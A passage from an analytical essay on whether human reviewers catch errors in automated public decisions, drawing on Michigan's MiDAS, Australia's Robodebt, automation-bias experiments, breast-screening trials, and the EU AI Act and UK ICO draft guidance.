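Suppose the referred cases started out as bad as the others, with 85 wrong accusations for every 15 correct ones. To reduce the wrong share to 44% without dropping any correct accusations, the investigators would have had to dismiss 73 of the 85 wrong ones, or 86%. That is twice the rate at which Allegheny County's hotline workers caught wrong flags. It would also mean that Michigan's investigators dismissed about 62,000 accusations, nearly as many as all the findings in the review. It seems more likely that the referred cases had better evidence from the start,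 and that the investigators account for only part of the gap. If MiDAS instead referred the more doubtful cases, the investigators would have had to catch more than 86% of the wrong accusations, which is harder to believe.

The review also left out people who had appealed, and they may have had unusually strong cases. This matters less, because appeals settled only 4,955 cases. Even if including those cases shrank the gap as much as possible, it would still be about 30 percentage points.

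The best evidence in the Michigan case for keeping a person involved is the computer's mistakes about intent. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Someone who misunderstands a form and someone who lies on it may receive the same overpayment, so an official has to judge whether the error was deliberate. Investigated cases produced fewer than a quarter of all reversals, so if the agency's explanation covers the whole review, the computer alone must have made more than half of these mistakes.

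### The mistake investigators did not stop

The investigators' own errors were mostly of another kind. By May 2017, the agency had rechecked 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the reversals. The case numbers in the table below are calculated from its percentages, and the last column is inferred from the reasons.

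| Reason for reversal | Share | Approximate cases | What might have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | 4,948 | A different agency rule |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | 1,031 | Reaching the claimant before deciding |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 515 | Reopening the case when it arrived |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 344 | Checking the calculation |
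| A hearing office sent the case back | 0.5% | 34 | Unclear |

Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. The agency averages this over 13 weeks and concludes that she earned $500 each week, including the eight in which she told the agency she had no wages. She now appears to have worked secretly while claiming benefits, and an investigator who checks only the arithmetic will not find the mistake.

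The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaging. Michigan then reversed findings that relied on it unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which was often hard to get. Some of the people it cleared may therefore have hidden wages, but the agency had no proper evidence of this.

The woman's case shows the difference between an error in a single case and an error built into a rule. An error in a single case occurs when somebody applies a sound rule to the wrong facts, such as another person's wages. A faulty rule gives the wrong result for everyone in the same position, even when it is applied correctly to accurate figures. A reviewer who compares a decision with the rule can catch the wrong facts but will confirm a wrong result that comes from the rule itself.

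The agency reversed about 1,900, or 20%, of the 9,500 staffed findings that did not involve averaging. That is still a poor record for accusations of fraud, but it suggests that many of the errors investigators failed to stop came from the agency's own policy.

Both sides can therefore cite the Michigan case. Defenders can point out that findings were far less reliable when nobody reviewed them, and that the computer could not distinguish mistakes from lies. Critics can reply that investigators let thousands of averaging cases through, and that each of those findings then looked as though a person had confirmed it. The case provides little evidence about accurate systems, because almost any reviewer will reduce the errors of a system that is wrong 85% of the time.

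Since August 2015, trained staff have decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they need more information. Bringing people back did not make the agency's decisions reliable in general. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41% of the decisions that came before them. But this figure covers all types of case, and claimants often brought facts to the hearing that the agency had never seen.

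The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017. About 3,000 of the people it had accused won a further $20 million in a settlement that a court approved in January 2024. That year, Kohl wrote that the agency was still taking money from the wages of some people who had missed the deadline to appeal.

### What Australian officials used to check

Australia's government made the same mistake for longer. Its Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how it happened.

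For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the earnings that people on benefits declared with those their employers reported to the tax office. Staff used the differences to select about 20,000 files a year, the ones most likely to involve a large overpayment, according to the commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). A compliance officer read each file and contacted the person. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to give more precise pay details. The department could demand money only after these steps. Officers seldom used averaging, and usually only when the person agreed that it matched their real income, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

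Robodebt made the recipient do the investigating. The department wrote to her, telling her to go online and explain the difference. If she did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often a whole year. It then recorded an overpayment for each fortnight in which the average was more than she could earn without losing benefit, and could add a 10% penalty.

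A student might earn $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then earn nothing and claim benefits from January to June. Australia's tax year starts in July, so averaging would turn her $13,000 into $500 in each of 26 fortnights. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100, the system would calculate that she had been overpaid $200 in each of 13 fortnights and demand $2,600, although she owed nothing. She could trigger the debt herself by truthfully giving her income for the year as $13,000. An expert who reported to the commission explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

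The department had reason to expect this. In its own 2014 analysis, just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. The commission's overview does not give the size of the differences, so the figure does not show how many people owed nothing. The law based entitlement on a person's actual earnings each fortnight, and lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for that law, also warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with it.

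From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another $1.751 billion in debts. The scheme was meant to save $4.8 billion but cost about $565 million more than it saved. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide.

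### The rule with and without people

The commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. The scheme's history suggests that the rule mattered at least as much, because the department applied it first with staff, then largely without them, and then with staff again.

In the first version, in July 2015, staff handled the cases manually, but they relied on the tax data when people did not answer, and the use of averaging rose sharply. About 60% of the 2,600 people in two pilots that year had not responded. The Robodebt Royal Commission concluded that this evidence should have led the department to expect about 60% of its planned reviews to produce debts that were probably inaccurate (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*).

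The online version of 2016 removed most of the staff. After a wave of complaints, Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, restored a manual step in 2017, requiring an official to act before the system could average anyone's income. In the second half of 2016, about 20% of people who got a letter had no debt, compared with about 48% under the revised version. The manual step seems to explain the increase, but the department made other changes at the same time, including suspending averaging for several months in many unfinished cases. From mid-2017 until the scheme ended, the department still used averaging for between 52% and 66% of debts.

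The manual step is also unusually good evidence for the critics' claim that review lowers scrutiny, because the commission had access to the internal documents. It accepted that Tudge, the minister, partly wanted to make the system work better. But it concluded that he also used the human check to protect a bad system, by repairing its public image and avoiding open scrutiny of its basic features.

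### Why the warnings failed

Some front-line staff noticed both kinds of error. In January 2017, a whistleblower listed faults that affected particular people, such as wages counted twice because the system had not recognized an employer's name. The department still had reviewers who could have corrected many of these faults, but according to the whistleblower, managers did not allow them to check the system's results against evidence that the person or employer had already provided.

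Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw that the method was wrong. In early 2016 she raised her concerns with her supervisor and an internal help desk, then with more senior managers. In January 2017 the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, assured staff that nothing had changed in how the department assessed income. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that Taylor wrote to her that there had been "a very dramatic change". The commission found that Campbell did not engage with Taylor's concerns. According to The Canberra Times, Taylor had warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and she retired in July 2017.

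Johnson (2023) reports in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* that other employees told the commission anonymously that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. These accounts show that some officers recognized the fault, but not how many, because people who write to an inquiry are not typical of the workforce. The commission also cautioned against treating the accounts as everyone's experience.

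Their warnings had little chance of success. Managers measured the scheme by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, and left staff concerns out of their briefings to the minister. When the whistleblower's account reached Tudge, he dictated a reply to the journalist within 15 minutes, but the reply did not address the incorrect debts.

Some senior officials already knew about the legal problem, so a caseworker's report could not have told them much. They had sent the proposal to Cabinet in 2015 without mentioning averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing that proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates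 complaints about government, in 2017. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people of corruption.

### Winning the case and leaving the rule

People who received a Robodebt demand could ask a tribunal to review it, and some won. Several tribunal members, including the law professor Terry Carney in March 2017, ruled that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. It recalculated each winner's debt as the tribunal directed and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other claimants could not easily learn about them.

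The commission concluded that Robodebt was a systemic failure on which individual review "could make no impression". This is a serious problem for the argument from contestation, because the tribunal members were independent, understood the law and could overturn decisions, yet their rulings helped only the people whose cases they heard. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), Carney asks how an individual review of a flawed automated decision would ever lead to systemic action.

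Robodebt's end suggests part of an answer. Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. But her case also led the department to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who said that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government then settled Amato's case and accepted a public court declaration to the same effect. An individual challenge did stop the rule once it reached a court whose decision the department could not limit to one person's debt, but this came four years late.

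Oversight of the whole system also failed at first. The Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017 and, after officials misled him, reported that it produced accurate debts on the available information. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. This is a problem for critics who would replace individual reviewers with institutional checks, because an institution can also give false assurance, and can do so for every decision at once. The Royal Commission recommended both kinds of protection, including a clear way for people to seek review of automated decisions and a public body to audit the systems. It also recommended that agencies open their rules to independent experts and listen to front-line staff.

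### What removing the reviewer took away

Both agencies lost a partial check on errors when they removed people. Michigan's computer treated innocent mistakes as fraud far more often when no investigator was involved, although it is uncertain how much the investigators contributed. Australia lost officers who used to ask people and their employers what had happened. These officers were valuable more for gathering evidence than for inspecting a machine's output, and an official who clicked "approve" on a debt calculated from averaged income would not have replaced them.

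Human review did little to prevent income averaging. Investigators in Michigan and staff in Australia's manual program both used the method, and neither agency rejected it until an outside body did, the US Department of Labor in Michigan and the Federal Court in Australia. Bringing back reviewers who must still average income would correct errors such as a duplicated employer, but not the student's $2,600 debt.

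Because reviewers are slow, they can still limit the damage from a bad rule even if they don't notice that it is bad. Robodebt's first budget covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken officers 43 years to review at 20,000 files a year. If they had worked at that pace from 2015 and wrongly averaged income in every file, they would have reached fewer than 90,000 people by the time the scheme ended, compared with the 381,000 who later received refunds. This protection has a drawback, since slow review also delays correct decisions. But the department counted officers' time only as an expense in its business case.

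## Can better design of the reviewer's job answer the critique?

Many of the reviewers who performed badly had jobs that few people could have done well. The mid-Atlantic bail judges generally decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, and Michigan's fraud investigators worked under a rule that averaged people's wages. Reformers conclude that the evidence discredits only badly designed review. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) attribute a reviewer's success to their skills and motivation, the tools they work with, and an organization that gives them time and clear responsibilities. They also acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand the conditions for effective oversight.

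That admission matters because the reformers' position could easily become impossible to refute. If they blame every failure on the design, no result could show that review doesn't work. They therefore have to say in advance which design should succeed and then test it. They also have to define success. According to Gaube and colleagues, it can mean that a person takes over when the system fails, that she detects its errors, or that she and the system together do better than either alone. A reviewer who checks a fairly accurate model has to meet the last standard, which is the most demanding, because her mistaken reversals can easily outweigh the errors she corrects.

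### Better judgement or more objections

A reviewer can catch a larger share of errors by objecting more often, without becoming more skilled. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s to study how people detect faint signals in noise, distinguishes a reviewer's readiness to object from her skill.

Imagine that each output gives the reviewer some amount of doubt. Wrong outputs usually give her more doubt than right ones, but not always. She objects whenever her doubt passes a threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more errors and also reverses more correct decisions. If her doubt becomes a better guide to which outputs are wrong, she can catch more errors without reversing more correct decisions. Psychologists call this ability discrimination (in the sense of telling things apart) and measure it as

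*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-reversal rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 0.5 for 69% and about −1.5 for 7%. A reviewer who objects equally often to right and wrong outputs has a *d′* of zero. On flagged reports, Allegheny County's hotline workers managed only about 0.2, though that figure rests on just 41 wrong flags.

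The table shows what four reviewers would do with 1,000 decisions, of which the machine got 100 wrong. The rates are rounded.

| Reviewer | *d′* | Catch rate | False-reversal rate | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 1 | 31% | 7% | 31 | 60 | 129 |
| Objects more readily | 1 | 69% | 31% | 69 | 278 | 309 |
| Discriminates better | 2 | 69% | 7% | 69 | 60 | 91 |
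| Discriminates better and objects less | 2 | 46% | 2% | 46 | 16 | 70 |

Two of these reviewers catch 69% of the errors, but one triples the number of wrong decisions while the other slightly reduces it. Reporting only the catch rate in a trial would hide this difference. A skilled reviewer who objects sparingly gets the best results, although she misses more than half of the machine's mistakes. This assumes, as before, that both kinds of error do equal harm.

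### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

People who have seen a suggested answer tend to look for reasons to accept it. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that they can compare the two.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar measures in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people online to look at pictures of meals and swap an ingredient to cut the carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Together, these groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who were immediately shown the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking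 hard. An official with a long queue would have good reason to type in any answer just to see the AI's.

An agency also needs to know whether reviewers who accept less bad advice still accept good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and his colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording their findings first seems to have made them more willing to disagree with the AI, but no better at judging when they should.

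German breast screening offers a more encouraging example. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women whose mammograms were read by 119 radiologists, some of whom used software with a "safety net". The radiologist gave her own reading, and the software alerted her only if she called a scan normal that it had rated highly suspicious. The alerts led radiologists to call back 541 women, 204 of whom had cancer. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so some of the difference may have other causes. A benefits agency could also use software to check its reviewers' decisions, but it would save little on staff because reviewers would still have to decide every case themselves.

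Deciding without help may also preserve the skill reviewers need to check the machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients, but the drop is what one would expect if people lose a skill they stop practicing.

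### Explanations and warnings

An explanation can make a machine's wrong answer more persuasive, even though it is meant to help the reviewer see where the machine went wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission questions. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

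Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested AI explanations on 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on. That difference could easily have been chance. The highlighted parts were often the wrong ones, but showing them to clinicians prevented few misdiagnoses.

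Explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. Across several experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind agreement when following them took much less effort than solving the maze. A welfare agency could apply this by replacing a list of weighted factors with a checkable statement, such as "the system counted the deposit of 3 March as income". An official could then ask the claimant where the deposit came from.

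Another approach is to warn reviewers about the system's faults. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre did this in an experiment on hiring and lending, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and then play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favored men strongly and Germans less so, while the "fair" models left both out.

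Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair, either alone or with one of the models. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had done. Participants could see how much weight the model gave each characteristic, and the researchers warned those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

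Despite the warning, professionals followed the generic model as much as others followed the fair one. Professionals working without a model favored women. Those with the fair model did not, and the generic model led its users to discriminate against women and Italians. Yet professionals followed neither model closely. Even when the model put one applicant two grades ahead, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Their own preferences for certain types of applicant affected their choices as much with a model as without one.

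These reviewers let discrimination through and failed to use good advice, but the design of the experiment gave them little chance to do better. They saw no facts about the applicants that the generic model lacked. Most would also have earned more by following whichever model they had, so they had a financial reason to accept discriminatory predictions. This incentive is realistic, since an employer may well reward staff for finding productive workers and not for treating candidates equally. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends providing such guidance and giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment tested neither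 measure.

### Accountability, test cases and time

Reviewers may check more carefully if they expect to have to explain their decisions. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students monitor a simulated flight with an automated aid that sometimes missed problems or gave bad instructions. Students overlooked fewer problems and followed fewer bad instructions if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Being accountable for something else, such as speed, did not have this effect.

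The finding suggests that managers can cause rubber-stamping by measuring the wrong thing. Robodebt's managers counted completed reviews and money saved, so staff were answerable for speed and savings. The students in the experiment only had to explain themselves, whereas a caseworker who becomes a moral crumple zone may lose her job over a fault she could not have seen. Fear of punishment could just make her quicker to object, or teach her to agree with the machine because agreement is easier to defend.

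Planted errors address a different problem, which is that people stop looking for things they rarely find. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A later study found the same tendency in newly trained airport screeners. To counter it, airports use software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then tells the screener whether she spotted it.

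An agency could do the same by slipping wrong refusals into a caseworker's queue and withdrawing them before they reach anyone. This would give her practice and feedback, and let her managers measure how many errors she catches. But Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report them, though no worse at telling them apart from non-targets. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback made people more willing to report them again for a while. Planted errors may therefore mostly make reviewers more willing to object. That is desirable when a miss could bring down an aircraft, and probably also when it stops someone's income, but it would do harm where false reversals are as bad as misses. Airports' long use of planted images shows that the method is practical, but not how many real weapons it has stopped, because nobody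 knows how many weapons screeners miss.

None of these measures helps a reviewer who has no time. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes about 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, which is about two months of full-time work for 75 doctors.

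Experiments on time pressure have had less dramatic results. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, with and without a time limit. In 7% of cases, experts abandoned a correct first estimate after receiving wrong AI advice. The time limit did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The experts always had time to look at the image, so we can infer little from this result about a doctor with 1.2 seconds. A limit on caseload is better understood as a precondition for the other measures than as a cure for automation bias.

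### Giving people fewer cases

If time is scarce, an agency can send reviewers only the cases in which the machine is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the machine makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and marks 200 as uncertain, including 60 of the wrong ones. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong decisions she sees and wrongly reverses 5% of the correct ones. If she sees only the uncertain cases, she corrects 36 errors and introduces 7, leaving 71. If she sees all 1,000, she corrects 60 and introduces 45, leaving 85. Reviewing the other 800 cases adds more errors than it removes because the machine's error rate there is below her break-even point.

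The MASAI trial, a randomized trial of more than 105,000 women, tested a related idea in Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Software scored each scan for cancer risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that this cut readings by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248, while the cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

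In the trial's final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in 2026, the new arrangement detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the old one, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The new arrangement therefore distinguished cancers from healthy scans better, and did not find more cancers just because radiologists called more scans suspicious. The improvement can be credited only to the arrangement as a whole, because the trial did not measure how often radiologists corrected the software. A person also still looked at every scan.

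Leaving people out of the "easy" cases is riskier. In the arithmetic above, 40 wrong decisions never reach the reviewer because the machine's confidence was high. The man with the broken leg would be among those cases, because nothing in his data looks unusual. Anyone whose case is not reviewed beforehand therefore needs a good way to contest the decision afterwards. What reviewers are told when they receive a case also matters. In a 2022 experiment on identifying animals in photographs, Bondi and colleagues found that people did best when they knew the AI had passed a picture to them but did not know its prediction.

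### Changing a real job

Most of these experiments lasted hours at most, whereas boredom builds up over weeks. This makes the study of eight university tutors by Faas and colleagues useful, small as it is. The tutors had to review at least five student conversations with the AI assistant each week, and most found this repetitive. After two months, the researchers added five features to the interface and changed the assistant itself:

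- The tutors could filter conversations, for example by length.
- They could save a conversation for later.
- They could share one with the other tutors.
- They received comments on their feedback.
- They could send a message to the student.
- The researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' earlier feedback.

The tutors most liked the filter, which let them pick conversations that interested them, and the sharing, which gave them a sense of community. They used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the researchers did not measure whether the tutors caught more errors. The filter could reduce the number caught if the assistant's mistakes were in conversations the tutors found dull.

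The more important finding may be that the interface could not make up for a missing standard. Nobody had told the tutors exactly how the assistant should behave, and one realized that he had criticized something in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that software can display a standard or help people discuss one, but somebody with authority has to choose it. This also applies outside teaching. Unless an agency decides what counts as a wrong output, its reviewers have no catch rate to improve. The professionals in the hiring experiment wanted much the same thing, guidance on when they should override.

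### What the law asks of the reviewer's job

Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable overseers to understand and interpret it, watch for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to override the system, stop it, or decide not to use it in a particular situation. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

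The experiments give little reason to expect much from the duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias. The hiring professionals knew that their system could lead them to discriminate and followed it anyway. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as simply notifying people. They also point out that the provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It can design the interface and write the instructions, but the organization using the system sets the workload and decides what staff must answer for. Article 26(2) requires that organization to assign competent people to oversight, but only the provider has a duty to make them aware of automation bias.

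Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that a provider wanting to show compliance may design its system to encourage doubt about every output. In signal detection terms, reviewers would then object more often without getting better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. Reversing correct decisions would harm the people those decisions concerned. Because the Act names only automation bias, it could push reviewers toward rejecting correct outputs.

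British law starts from the individual decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), sets out when human involvement is meaningful enough to take a decision outside the new Articles 22A to 22D. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
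- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should check each decision before it takes effect, and the organization should record how she did so. Occasional spot checks do not count as human involvement, because the decisions nobody checks have none. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either.

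| | AI Act, Article 14(4) | UK draft test |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The system's provider | The organization making the decision |
| What they have to secure | People who are able to oversee the system | A person who actually considers each decision |
| What happens otherwise | The system does not comply | The decision is solely automated and needs the four safeguards |
| Limit on caseload | None | None |
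| Minimum catch rate | None | None |

The British test is harder to meet with a token reviewer because it concerns what she does, not just what she could do. Neither law requires her to be good at reviewing decisions. An official who conscientiously considers every case but never notices an error passes the British test, and a company could satisfy much of Article 14(4) with a well-written manual and a working stop button.

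For its recruitment report, *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO asked employers how they used tools that score job applicants. Most said the tools only supported managers' decisions, but the evidence often suggested that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at low scorers. In the report's case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review them all, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated.

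Because of this uneven attention, she may notice that a green candidate is unsuitable, but she will hardly ever find a good candidate among the red. The people with the strongest reason to want a reviewer do not get one, and the training did not change this.

The draft rules for review on request are better designed in one respect. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a reviewer should see the original data and consider any new evidence the person supplies. Independent evidence was the most plausible explanation of why some reviewers catch errors, and the test for earlier involvement does not guarantee it. The organization should also monitor how often its reviewers change decisions, since frequent changes may reveal a fault in the system. Individual complaints could then lead to a repair of the whole system, which did not happen for years under Robodebt. The ICO (2026)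 closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May and intends the finished guidance to inform a statutory code of practice.

### The person who decides and the person who checks

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that computer scientists, legal scholars and others often confuse two jobs when they write about human involvement in AI. In the first, which they compare to a gate, the decision cannot happen without a person, who is part of it. An official who must sign every refusal has this job, even if she signs without reading. In the second, which they compare to a switch, a person stands outside a process that would run without him and can step in to correct it, like an engineer who watches an automated system and can halt it.

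On their reading, Article 22 of the GDPR requires a person to review decisions before they take effect, while Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene effectively. A reviewer who approves everything provides no oversight. Someone who is able to intervene, and has been prepared by the organization to do so, may protect people better even if she is not involved in most decisions.

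The distinction also separates the arguments for human review. Those who think that a defendant deserves a judge who makes the sentence her own want a gate, and no amount of outside monitoring would satisfy them. Those who mainly want fewer errors should care more about the switch. If a legislature asks one official to perform both functions in every case, the official may perform neither.

Often the same caseworker uses a tool to make decisions and oversees it. Baum and Laux do not object to this in principle, but they warn that it creates a conflict. A caseworker who makes decisions with a tool all day is badly placed to question it, partly because it may have come to shape how she sees a case. They suggest having someone else in the organization look for patterns across many decisions, and having the software show the caseworker where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

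Separating the two jobs would have helped in Michigan, where no investigator could tell from a single file that averaging was wrong, but someone who compared thousands of files might have. However, a person who steps in only when something goes wrong will see few real errors, so she is likely to miss them for the same reason that baggage screeners miss rare weapons. And if she reviews decisions only in weekly batches after they take effect, she can improve later decisions but can't help someone who has already lost a benefit. Separating the jobs therefore does not replace a right to contest decisions.

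### Paying for it and proving it

Critics object to all these proposals on the ground that good review uses up the staff time agencies automate to save. The ICO's recruitment report acknowledges that employers' tools are explicitly designed to reduce human labor. Reviewers who decide before seeing the algorithm's output take as long as they would without it, a second overseer must be paid, and carefully reviewing every refusal may cost more than the software saves. Critics therefore expect an agency that has promised savings to cut back the review until reviewers do nothing but sign off on the algorithm's decisions.

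The Swedish trial is the best reply to the critique because it improved results with 44% fewer readings. It moved human attention to where it was most useful, rather than having people approve the machine's work. But it started from a service in which two specialists read everything, and an agency with one hurried clerk per thousand cases has no spare staff time to redirect. For decisions like benefit refusals, an honest calculation would include the reviewers' time from the start, and defenders of review can accept that some automation would then no longer be worth buying.

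The critics also demand proof that human oversight works before a system is used. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine proposes that the AI Act require randomized trials of human oversight before a high-risk system reaches the market. If a system showed biases that its overseers could not prevent, nobody should use it in that form. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, comes close to the critics' view when it warns that simply adding a human does not inherently improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

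A basic test would not be expensive. An agency could give its reviewers 200 outputs it knows are wrong, mixed with 1,000 it knows are right. At ten minutes a case, the review would take 200 hours. If the reviewers caught 60% of the errors and reversed 5% of the correct outputs, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points for the first figure and just over one point for the second. A more realistic test would need to make the wrong outputs rarer by spreading them over a longer period of ordinary work. The agency should also repeat the test every year or two, in case its staff lose their skills.

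A test like this can include only errors that somebody already recognizes. Michigan's agency would not have planted a case of averaged wages, because it believed averaging was correct. So a good result would show that reviewers can catch wrong names, missing documents and misread deposits, but not that the rule they apply is lawful.

Outside the laboratory, the design changes with the best results come from breast screening, where biopsies and later diagnoses eventually show which readings were correct. Radiologists can learn from those findings, and researchers can use them to compare ways of working. A welfare office seldom finds out whether a claimant it refused was entitled to the money. Until it does, through appeals, random rechecks or planted cases, it cannot tell whether a redesign improves its reviewers' judgement or only changes how often they object.
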